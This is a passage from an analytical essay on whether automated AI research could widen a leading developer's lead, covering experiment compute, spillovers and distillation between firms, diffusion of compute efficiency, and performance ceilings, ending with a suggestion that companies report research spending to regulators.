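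A shortage of compute for experiments would slow both developers. Chan and colleagues report limited evidence that software progress could not accelerate by itself if useful experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. But the leader has more compute for experiments, so a shortage would also make compute more important to the lead. By contrast, if a training run takes three months whatever the developer's size, the leader can't use extra researchers to finish it sooner.

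#### Spillovers

The fifth premise is the weakest. Knowledge has spread between AI companies within months, and followers have also gained from distillation. If Birch can copy each of Aspen's methods after six months, Birch's software can't fall years behind Aspen's.

Faster algorithmic progress can shorten a lead in time while increasing it in capability, which would make months of lag a misleading measure. At present rates, with compute growing 5x a year and algorithms improving 6x, a follower with a tenth of the compute and methods six months old is 11 months behind. If automated research raised algorithmic progress to 100x a year, an illustrative figure, the lag would fall to nine months. But the gap in effective compute would rise from about 24-fold to 100-fold, because the leader would have improved its algorithms much more in the last six months (own arithmetic).

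Spillovers could also slow. Companies first use their most capable research systems internally, where competitors can't query or distill them. The AI Futures Project expects both countries to tighten security but thinks strict secrecy would drive some researchers away.

#### Diffusion and ceilings

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) shows how a lead can last even when every improvement spreads. It describes two effects of cheaper computing and better algorithms. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less to reach each year. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same spending buys a better model each year. An improvement that lets a small developer match last year's leader also lets the leader train a better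 model, so the developers with the most compute keep reaching new capabilities first.

This explains why a lead persists, but not why it would widen. If every developer gets each improvement at the same time, the ratio of their effective compute stays the same. The paper gives two reasons why the lead might grow in practice: the largest investors increase their spending faster than others, and they keep some of their methods private. A footnote adds that leaders might use their models as automated workers to improve hardware and algorithms. The argument for a widening lead therefore depends on discoveries spreading slowly relative to the pace of research, and nobody has measured whether they would.

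A lead can also lose its value when models approach a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so more compute would barely improve them. For AI research as a whole, nobody knows where the ceiling is. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as developers approach physical limits. Until then, a small advantage may be very valuable in direct contests such as financial trading, where the slightly better system takes most of the gain.

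Chan and colleagues conclude that automation has not yet made progress self-sustaining, and Ho wrote in April 2026 that the gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". Better estimates would require knowing how much of companies' research spending goes to staff, to compute for experiments and to compute for running AI researchers. Companies keep these figures private, but Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report them to regulators and independent auditors.
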